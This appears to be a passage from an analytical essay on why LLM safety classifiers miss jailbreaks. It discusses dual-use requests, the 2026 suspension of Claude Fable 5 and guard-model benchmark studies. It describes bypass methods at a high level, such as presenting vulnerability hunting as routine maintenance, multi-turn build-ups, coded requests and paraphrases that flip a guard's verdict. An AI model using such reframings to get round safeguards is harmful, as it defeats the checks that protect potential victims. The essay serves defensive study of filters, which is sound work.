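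### Separating the gaps from poor generalisation

If the gaps matter in practice, a filter should improve when it has more text to read or more reasoning steps, even without new training. Some of the results from Wang and colleagues fit this prediction. Having a second LLM summarise each request first helped against requests split within one message. The generalisation view can also explain this result, if writing a summary helps the model use knowledge it already has. Neither summaries nor access to earlier turns reliably stopped multi-turn attacks.

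A clearer test would use a new code for every conversation, so that no training set could contain it, and compare the same guard with and without the key. If the guard caught the coded recipes only when it had the key, its failures without the key would be due to missing information. If it failed with the key but succeeded when it could write out the decoded text first, the cause would be too little computation. If it failed even on the decoded text, the problem would be its judgement, which better training might fix.

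## The view that many jailbreaks are ordinary requests

Even a better filter can't distinguish honest users from malicious ones if they send the same text. For example, a tenant who has lost a key and a burglar may both ask how to open a cheap door lock. Such a request is dual-use, meaning it is legitimate from some people and harmful from others. On this view, the hardest jailbreaks are in distribution relative to both the filter's training data and ordinary user traffic. They are hard to label because the right label depends on facts that the text doesn't contain.

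### Why a filter that reads only the text must err

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that request $x$ serves harm, taken over everyone who sends it. A filter that reads only $x$ has to treat all these people alike, or treat them differently at random. If it blocks $x$ with probability $b$, its error rate on this request is

$$b\,\big(1-h(x)\big) + (1-b)\,h(x) \;\ge\; \min\big(h(x),\,1-h(x)\big).$$

The right-hand side is zero only when $h(x)$ is 0 or 1, so every such filter makes mistakes when $h(x)$ is between them. The same limit applied to the greenhouse reply, but in that case an earlier message contained the missing key. Here the missing fact is the sender's intention, which may not appear anywhere in the conversation.

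The filter also flags the same share $b$ of harmful and harmless senders of this text, so its recall on the text equals its false positive rate. An OOD detector doesn't help either, because the request is in-distribution.

Suppose 1,000 people submit the same piece of code and ask a model to repair it. Five of them want to find its weaknesses and attack systems that run it, so $h(x)$ is 0.5%. An operator who can check who is asking might run an access programme that approves 900 of the 995 honest people and wrongly approves one of the five would-be attackers. These approval figures are invented to illustrate what the operator has to weigh.

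| Policy | Honest people refused | People with bad intent served |
|---|---|---|
| Block everyone | 995 | 0 |
| Block no one | 0 | 5 |
| Serve only approved people | 95 | 1 |

Blocking no one is right 99.5% of the time, so accuracy is a poor guide here. The choice depends on how much worse it is to serve an attacker than to refuse an honest person. If serving one attacker is as bad as refusing $k$ honest people, the total harm, measured in honest people refused, is 995 for blocking everyone, $5k$ for blocking no one and $95 + k$ for using the check. Blocking no one is best when $k$ is below about 24, blocking everyone is best when $k$ is above 900, and the check is best in between.

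The check works by splitting one group into two with different risks. An operator should block a request when $h$ exceeds $1/(1+k)$, which is about 1% if $k$ is 100. For the whole group, $h$ is 0.5%, which is below that threshold. Among approved people, the share with bad intent is 1 in 901, or 0.1%, and among the rest it is 4 in 99, or 4%. The operator can therefore serve the first group and refuse the second, although both sent identical text.

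Checking also has drawbacks, since the 95 honest people it excludes might be students or volunteers with no employer to vouch for them. Rerouting requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, makes each false positive less harmful and so justifies flagging more requests.

### How to label a dual-use request

Somebody has to decide which label a dual-use request gets in a guard's training data. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Fable 5 model into four categories:

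| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until the company has better ways to identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
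| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases in the high-risk category differ only in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The label "block" reflects a decision that missing a harmful request in this category is worse than refusing a legitimate one, so it doesn't mean that the sender is malicious. Security professionals do this sort of work every day, and a guard that learns the label perfectly will still refuse them.

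A request to repair code is benign if it involves fixing a simple or known flaw, low-risk if it involves finding a flaw that other models could also find, and high-risk if it involves finding one that only top security experts could identify. To tell these cases apart, a filter would have to judge how hard the flaw is to find, which might take nearly as much computation as finding it. The correct label can also change when another company releases a better model, because several models may now be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 could find last month.

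Tests of filters can easily miss this problem. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 expert-written prompts about threats to national security and public safety, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one. But the two prompts in a pair are different texts, so a good enough filter could label them all correctly. No filter could do that for a request that honest and malicious people word identically, because the same text would need both labels.

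### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over this kind of request took one of the most capable public models offline for more than two weeks in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it, mostly defenders of important software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but when its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic warned at launch that the same queries could be beneficial from professionals and dangerous from malicious actors.

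The company said these switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one the day after launch.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards by presenting the work as routine maintenance instead of asking for a security assessment. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico report that Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

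On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The rule depended on who was asking, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, which was equivalent to blocking all 1,000 people in the example above. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal" and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

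A senior official also complained that Anthropic's handling of the weakness had damaged the government's trust, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to the Financial Express summary, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion with the company.

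On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, as iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier trained to catch the behaviour that Amazon had reported. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own post, claims that the classifier blocks this one technique in over 99% of cases. The post says that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more. It also reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's approval would carry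 some weight because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but the source for that approval is Anthropic.

The rise in false positives is expected under the overlap view. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris had argued during the suspension that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that any attempt to block them would make the model worse at repairing code. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's invitation. Her claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour looks too strong if the 99% figure is right, but she was correct, at least in direction, that blocking the prompts would make the model less useful for defence. In July she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

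### Whether the bypass gave anyone a new capability

Anthropic accepts that the technique reached a behaviour that Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block, even if only as a precaution. Moussouris doesn't consider it a bypass, because defenders need to be able to ask for fixes and tests of those fixes. The larger disagreement is about how useful Fable 5's answers were to an attacker. According to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government's position is that the bypass gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. If so, anyone could have had the hacking skills that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners.

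Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code in its post of 30 June.

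Moussouris supports Anthropic on this point. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Dozens of security practitioners, including her, signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". However, the other signatories had not read Amazon's findings, and most of them use these models in their work and wanted access back.

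The evidence favours Anthropic on the reported outputs, because weaker models could reproduce them, but it doesn't settle what else the method might have produced. Anthropic's comparison used the same known and planted flaws, which are a poor test of whether a model can find something that no other model can. To address the government's concern directly, someone would have to apply the method to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and see whether the original classifiers were triggered. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes no such test.

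AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns more generally that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains. An attacker with a single target needs only one behaviour that works against it.

### A separate claim about Fable 5

Amazon's findings are easy to confuse with a claim by a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after the launch, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 with an elaborate method involving several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic rejected the claim, saying that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic said Pliny had bypassed the model's own conversational refusals, but the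 separate classifiers that guard against the most serious harms remained in place.

If that is right, the case is about the target model's training, not the filter. It is also weak evidence for the overlap view, because most customers don't prompt a model through several coordinated agents. As in the Amazon case, Anthropic's defence depended on how little the user had gained.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

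After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each step is meant to be several times worse than the last. Raters add up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist, including other models.
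- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or attack types for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique, with a full score for anything already public.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if nobody can fix the weakness soon.

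Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would produce the same model behaviour but have a capability gain of zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since published a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes version 1.0, which scores four components from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. A gain of three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. A scope of three means the technique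 works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. Capability gain again matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Both frameworks replace the question "was it bypassed?" with "what was gained?" In simplified form, let $g(x)$ be what an answer to request $x$ gives a malicious user beyond existing tools. The harm that a filter adds by letting requests through is then roughly

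$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ passes}\}\big].$$

Neither framework uses this formula, but it shows why the change matters for dual-use requests. An operator who can't get $h(x)$ to 0 or 1 may still be able to judge $g(x)$. If $g(x)$ is zero, passing the request adds no harm even when the sender is malicious, so the operator has no reason to refuse the honest senders. Recall, by contrast, counts every missed item equally.

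The frameworks don't resolve the argument about Fable 5, because the rating depends on the capability gain, which the two sides dispute. On Anthropic's account the gain was zero and the bypass would be CJS-0. On the government's account the gain was close to the maximum, and a technique that resembles an ordinary request would probably also score high for discoverability.

Because the baseline moves with the market, if five companies' models can all do the same harmful task, a jailbreak of any one of them adds nothing beyond the other four, and each scores zero. Yet an attacker would lose something if all five refused. The Forum partly allows for this by stressing that developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero under their normal policies.

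Another objection, which Techzine raised against Anthropic's draft, is that AI companies are writing the standard by which others will judge them. Techzine also noted that OpenAI was not among the named partners. OpenAI's role in the Forum resolves the complaint about its absence, but the first objection still applies because the Forum is also an industry group.

### Intent may show over a whole conversation

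A filter doesn't have to judge each message alone. Someone who asks for a repair and then wants to know which companies still run the old version has revealed more than the repair request did. If the messages $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are independent once the sender's intent is fixed, the odds of bad intent are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bad} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)}{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{bad})}{\Pr(\text{honest})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr(x_i \mid \text{bad})}{\Pr(x_i \mid \text{honest})}.$$

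In the example of 1,000 people, the odds of bad intent start at 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Suppose a user sends five more messages, each three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest engineer. Together they multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, to 243 to 199, and raise the probability of bad intent from 0.5% to 55%, though none of the five would be enough by itself.

This reply works well against gradual build-ups, which usually end in a request that is no longer ambiguous. It is also one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, to look for attacks that span many requests. The company concedes that this is a real drawback for its customers.

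An attacker who has read the formula can keep every ratio close to one by writing only what an honest engineer would write. A professional who breaks into a client's network with permission may also send the same messages, in the same order, as a criminal. Both can claim to be authorised, and the contract that would prove it is outside the conversation. A longer record therefore reduces the overlap between honest and malicious use but does not remove it, and the remaining cases call for some check on the user's identity.

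### Many attacks do look unusual

The overlap view also can't explain all jailbreaks, since people rarely send ordinary requests in Morse code or add machine-optimised strings to them. In most such attacks the underlying request is plainly harmful and $h(x)$ is close to 1, so a filter that identified the request could block it with little risk of blocking an ordinary one.

Such disguises still work against some of the latest systems. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, describes tests of four leading models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques to build 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,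 but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fable 5 was therefore jailbroken by requests for routine maintenance, then withstood a large collection of elaborate tricks a few weeks later. One explanation is that as filters learn to catch strange prompts, the remaining bypasses look increasingly like legitimate work. But FAR.AI tested the model after Anthropic had added the new classifier, and it looked for broad jailbreaks, while Amazon's jailbreak was probably narrow. A single case also can't show what share of successful attacks are ordinary requests.

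The rise in false positives on harmless code could come from an unavoidable overlap with harmful requests, or from a crude classifier boundary that misses differences a better classifier could learn. Security experts could help distinguish these explanations by judging a sample of requests from users whose intentions later became known, with the senders' identities removed. If the experts could pick out the malicious requests from the text alone, better training could reduce the errors. If they did no better than chance, the operator would need to know more about the sender.

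## Do guard models fail because the attacks are unfamiliar?

If guard models fail because attacks are unfamiliar, they should do worse on attacks from sources missing from their training data. Guards usually do score lower on new test sets, but lower scores can have other causes, and most published tests can't separate those from unfamiliarity.

### Why a score falls on a new test set

Suppose the cooking service's guard labels 95% of requests correctly on its old test set and 70% on a new one. There are at least five possible causes:

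- The new requests have an unfamiliar form, such as verse, which the guard would handle well if its training data had included some.
- The new requests are harder, so even a guard trained on similar ones would make many mistakes.
- The new test set follows a different policy, for instance because its authors count cake as bread.
- Some of the new labels are wrong.
- The old score was too high because prompts from the old test set had leaked into the guard's training data, which researchers call contamination.

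Only the first of these supports the generalisation view.

Label errors alone can cost several points. For the WildGuard test set, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had three people label each item. On whether a prompt was harmful, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4's labels, which the team used to check the training data, differed from the majority human label on 8% of the prompts in an audit. If a guard's true accuracy is $a$ and a random share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is

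$$a(1-\epsilon) + (1-a)\epsilon.$$

With $a = 95\%$ and $\epsilon = 8\%$, this is 87.8%, about seven points too low.

### Leaving one dataset out

The most careful test of unfamiliarity uses linear probes on the activations of open chat models, not fine-tuned guards. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to make a model reveal a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

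Researchers usually test such classifiers by cross-validation. They mix all the datasets, split the mixture into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, so nearly every test prompt has very similar prompts in the training data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 rounds.

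The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If $S$ is the classifier's score, $x^+$ a random harmful prompt and $x^-$ a random harmless one, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big(S(x^+) > S(x^-)\big).$$

An AUC of 1 means every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the chat model, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn, a difference of 8.4 points. The share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. Across four models from three families, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some of it may be an artefact of pooling, because the leave-one-out figure combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may not use the same scale. But the AUC within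 single datasets also ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

Six of the datasets came with an official test set, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
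| Enron | Ordinary company email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulative and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The large drops are unlikely to come from the prompts being harder. A probe trained on similar prompts labels 99.5% of the Mosscap prompts correctly, so they aren't inherently hard. Random label errors are also an unlikely cause, because they would lower the scores in both columns. The two columns use somewhat different samples from each dataset, but this is unlikely to explain drops of 15 to 25 points.

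The Enron result is the clearest case of unfamiliarity. All these emails count as harmless, but the probe flagged 17% of them when its training data included no Enron emails, up from under 1% when it did. The benchmark's other email collections consist almost entirely of prompt injections, so the probe had probably learnt to treat email as a sign of attack.

Fomin looked for such shortcuts by splitting the activations into features that each stand for one recognisable pattern. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, then

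$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

measures how much of the weight survives the worst omission. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 lost at least half their weight when one particular dataset was missing. Another classifier could tell from the features which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Since six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, recognising the dataset is often enough to get the label right.

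Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop, because removing all 14 changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features apparently carry the same information. When he removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about its harm, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other.

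This design can't rule out differences in policy as an explanation. A probe trained on part of a dataset learns the form of its prompts and its definition of harm, and it loses both when the dataset is left out. The 18 datasets cover quite different offences. Results for Llama Guard 3 8B, which Fomin ran without retraining, show how much policy matters. It caught 97% of the plain harmful requests, 29% of the jailbreaks, 27% of the prompt injections hidden in documents and emails, and 15% of the attempts to extract a password. The last figure is probably weak evidence about unfamiliarity, because the guard's policy covers harmful content and a request for a password contains none. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to detect attacks, caught every password attempt but only 37% of the plain harmful requests.

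The instructions given to a general model also affected its results. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge the prompts, using four versions of the instructions. Depending on the version, it caught between 11% and 93% of prompt injections and flagged between 0.5% and 19% of harmless prompts. The attacks were equally unfamiliar each time, so unfamiliarity can't explain this variation.

It is also unclear what was unfamiliar to the probes. If it was the type of attack, accuracy should be much lower when every dataset of that type is left out than when only one is. For jailbreaks, accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. Training on one jailbreak dataset apparently did little to help the probes with another, and they may have depended more on each dataset's style and formatting. This evidence is weak because Fomin's jailbreak category had only two datasets and some of the mixed datasets also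 contain jailbreaks.

### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten existing guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark scores may be misleading, possibly because of training data contamination, and that Granite may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where operators expect new attacks.

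However, the two groups of prompts are not comparable. The paper's text names three public collections, which by its counts hold about 900 prompts. A diagram adds about 500 harmless conversations from a fourth, which would bring the total close to 1,300. The totals for the whole test imply that the public group had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new group had 135 harmful and 10 harmless ones. A guard that let every prompt through would therefore be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, and would seem to generalise badly even though it treated both groups the same way.

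Recall avoids this problem because it counts only harmful prompts. Young doesn't report it separately for the two groups, but the published totals confine it to a narrow range:

| Guard | Reported accuracy, public → new | Implied recall, public | Implied recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
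| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges depend on how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each guard labelled correctly. The three strongest guards lost a lot of recall, but Llama Guard's reported drop of 26 points seems to come almost entirely from the smaller share of harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in both groups but failed to pass 34% of the harmless ones, so it is a doubtful recommendation.

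Unfamiliar form is only one possible reason for the large drop in Qwen3Guard's recall. The new prompts may also be harder than the public ones. More than half of them present a request as business or research, and Young acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to succeed. No guard labelled more than 51% of the new prompts correctly, as we would expect if they were hard for all guards.

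Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the vendor database. In another, the user asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), which any introductory security course would cover. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, at 0.89 on a similar scale, so random labelling errors are probably rare. But they may have applied a stricter policy than the guards' developers intended.

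Contamination is plausible, since one of the public collections contains jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 that later developers could easily have used in training. Young accepts that the results can't prove it. Testing for it would require new prompts as blunt as the old ones, but most of the new prompts in the study are deliberately subtler.

### Rewordings with no attacker

Researchers can keep the topic and the policy the same by changing only the wording of a request that a model handles correctly. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) did something close to this with chat models in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* They started with harmful questions that the models refused and generated many ordinary questions related to each one. They did not ask for deceptive wording or revise the questions based on the target model's answers. The attack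 success rate was 82% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-3.5.

Addepalli and colleagues argue that these questions, unlike most jailbreaks, resemble ordinary pretraining text, and that even a minor shift away from the safety training data is enough to stop a model from refusing. If so, an OOD detector fitted to everyday traffic can classify a question as normal even though it differs from the model's safety training data.

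The test had no attacker in the usual sense, but its success rates resemble an attacker's. Each original could have hundreds of questions based on it, so the rates apparently measure the chance that at least one works. The questions also contained details taken from harmful answers, which the paper reports make an unsafe reply more likely. They are therefore more than rewordings, and some may be harder to judge than the originals.

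GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, but Galisai and colleagues found in 2026 that newer chat models still have trouble with changes of style. For guards, the closest follow-up is *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which tested six open guards on reworded answers instead of reworded prompts. A language model paraphrased each answer several times, then removed paraphrases that had changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if at least one remaining paraphrase changed the guard's verdict.

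Paraphrasing flipped the verdict on fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had scored as clearly safe, but on 36% to 75% of those it had scored as clearly unsafe, depending on the guard. Flips from unsafe to safe are dangerous because they would let a reworded harmful answer past the filter. However, round rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers were scored as clearly unsafe. The model that checked the paraphrases was also small, so some of them may have been milder than the original answers.

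Pinneri and Louizos also had the answers rewritten in styles that guards probably rarely receive, including legal jargon, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. Among clearly safe answers, the flip rate rose from 0.25% with ordinary paraphrases to 6.5% with these styles for Llama Guard 3 8B, and from 0.06% to 19% for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. The intended meaning and the policy were the same, so this is good evidence that an unusual style alone can change a guard's verdict.

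These flips are all false positives, so they are much weaker evidence about missed attacks. Among clearly unsafe answers, the unusual styles raised Llama Guard's flip rate from 50% to 58% but lowered Granite's from 60% to 20%. Granite seems to have treated unusual style as a sign of harm, as related models did with unusual spelling in Bassani and Sanchez's tests.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give similar scores to all paraphrases of an answer. This cut Llama Guard's average flip rate on ordinary paraphrases from 45% to 25%. The improvement carried over only partly to the unusual styles, which the training had not included. On those, both guards flipped less often on clearly unsafe answers but more often on clearly safe ones, and Granite's flip rate on safe answers rose from 19% to 27%.

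### A new test set from a familiar source

A good score on a new dataset would count against the generalisation view if the dataset were really unfamiliar. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports such a score for Arbiter, a guard that writes a short case for calling the prompt safe and another for calling it unsafe before it decides. The researchers trained one version on WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, and tested it on the jailbreak dataset WildJailbreak in what they call an out-of-domain evaluation. This version caught 96% of the harmful prompts and flagged 7.6% of the harmless ones.

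Rao and colleagues made the disguised prompts in WildGuardMix with WildTeaming, a procedure that extracts jailbreak tactics from real conversations and applies several of them to a plain request. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from an overlapping team, introduced the procedure and describes its use in building WildJailbreak. Arbiter therefore trained on thousands of prompts produced in much the same way as the test prompts. The result shows that it can handle new examples of a familiar kind, which cross-validation would also have shown.

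The headline score also makes the guard look better than it is. Islam and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.6%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful. About 90% of the WildJailbreak test set is harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score about 95%. Arbiter's low false positive rate is better evidence that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, although that rate is based on only about 210 harmless prompts.

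Arbiter does worse on less closely related datasets. On AEGIS2.0, the version trained on WildGuardMix caught 92% of the harmful prompts but flagged 38% of the harmless ones, compared with 6% on the WildGuardMix test set. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 13% of the same harmless prompts, so they weren't unusually hard.

A difference in policy could explain much of this. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh and Varshney, 2025) describes 12 main harm categories and a labelling process that used both human annotators and a jury of language models. WildGuardMix has its own 13 categories and a different labelling process. Arbiter's recall was higher on AEGIS2.0 than on its home test set, so it had no general difficulty recognising harmful prompts there. It apparently drew a stricter line between safe and unsafe.

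The same explanation doesn't work as well for ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations labeled for toxicity. Arbiter trained on ToxicChat missed 36% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, while the version trained on WildGuardMix missed 14%. Both flagged between 6% and 7% of the harmless prompts, so the ToxicChat version wasn't just more permissive overall. It could have missed the extra prompts because their disguises were unfamiliar, or because ToxicChat uses a narrower definition of harm.

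### Separating the causes

The table shows which alternatives to unfamiliarity each design can rule out.

| Test | Harder prompts | Different policy | Random label errors | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, leaving out one dataset | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes, in the probes' own training data |
| Young, public and new prompts | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Addepalli and colleagues, related questions | No | Mostly | Partly | No |
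| Pinneri and Louizos, ordinary and unusual styles | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Islam and colleagues, WildGuardMix to AEGIS2.0 | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly |

Together, the results of Fomin and of Pinneri and Louizos are good evidence that unfamiliar text causes errors even without an attacker. The clearest examples are false positives on company email and on safe answers in odd styles. It is less certain how much unfamiliarity contributes to missed jailbreaks, because the largest drops in recall come from tests that also changed the difficulty or the policy.

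A better experiment would start with a guard whose fine-tuning data the researchers control, as Feng, Srivastava and colleagues did for their benchmark. After training it, the researchers would write new requests and keep them private to prevent contamination. They would pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one and write both in plain prose and in an unfamiliar form such as verse. Several people would label the plain versions under the guard's written policy. The researchers would discard any request on which the labellers disagreed and give each remaining verse version the same label as its plain version. Policy and label errors would then be the same for both forms.

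They would also train a second guard on the same requests, with some of them in verse. Let $A_0$ be the AUC of the guard trained without verse and $A_1$ that of the guard trained with it. The first guard's loss on verse splits into two parts:

$$A_0(\text{plain}) - A_0(\text{verse}) = \big[A_1(\text{verse}) - A_0(\text{verse})\big] + \big[A_0(\text{plain}) - A_1(\text{verse})\big].$$

Training on verse removes the loss in the first bracket, so that bracket measures unfamiliarity. The second bracket measures difficulty, because it is the loss that remains after such training. Suppose the first guard's AUC is 0.98 on plain requests and 0.80 on verse, and the second guard's is 0.93 on verse. Unfamiliarity would then account for 0.13 of the 0.18 loss, and difficulty for the other 0.05.

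Two further comparisons would help explain the guard's score on the old benchmark. If the same people relabelled the benchmark's prompts under the guard's policy, the change in the score would show how much policy differences and label errors had affected it. If the guard still did better on the relabelled prompts than on new prompts that were equally blunt and covered the same topics, contamination would be the likely reason.

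The experiment would need more prompts than Young's 145, which give a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing that to three would take about 1,070 harmful prompts in each form. The researchers would also have to choose the forms before trying any of them on the guard, because if they kept only those that worked, they would partly be measuring their own skill as attackers.

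## Can unfamiliar inputs be flagged without blocking harmless ones?

A guard may make mistakes on messages unlike its training data, so an operator could add a second detector that measures how unfamiliar each message is. This detector can flag harmless messages in languages and formats that the training data lack, and it can miss the many jailbreaks that read like everyday conversation. In published tests, such detectors have helped guards catch more jailbreaks, though often with too many false alarms for a large service.

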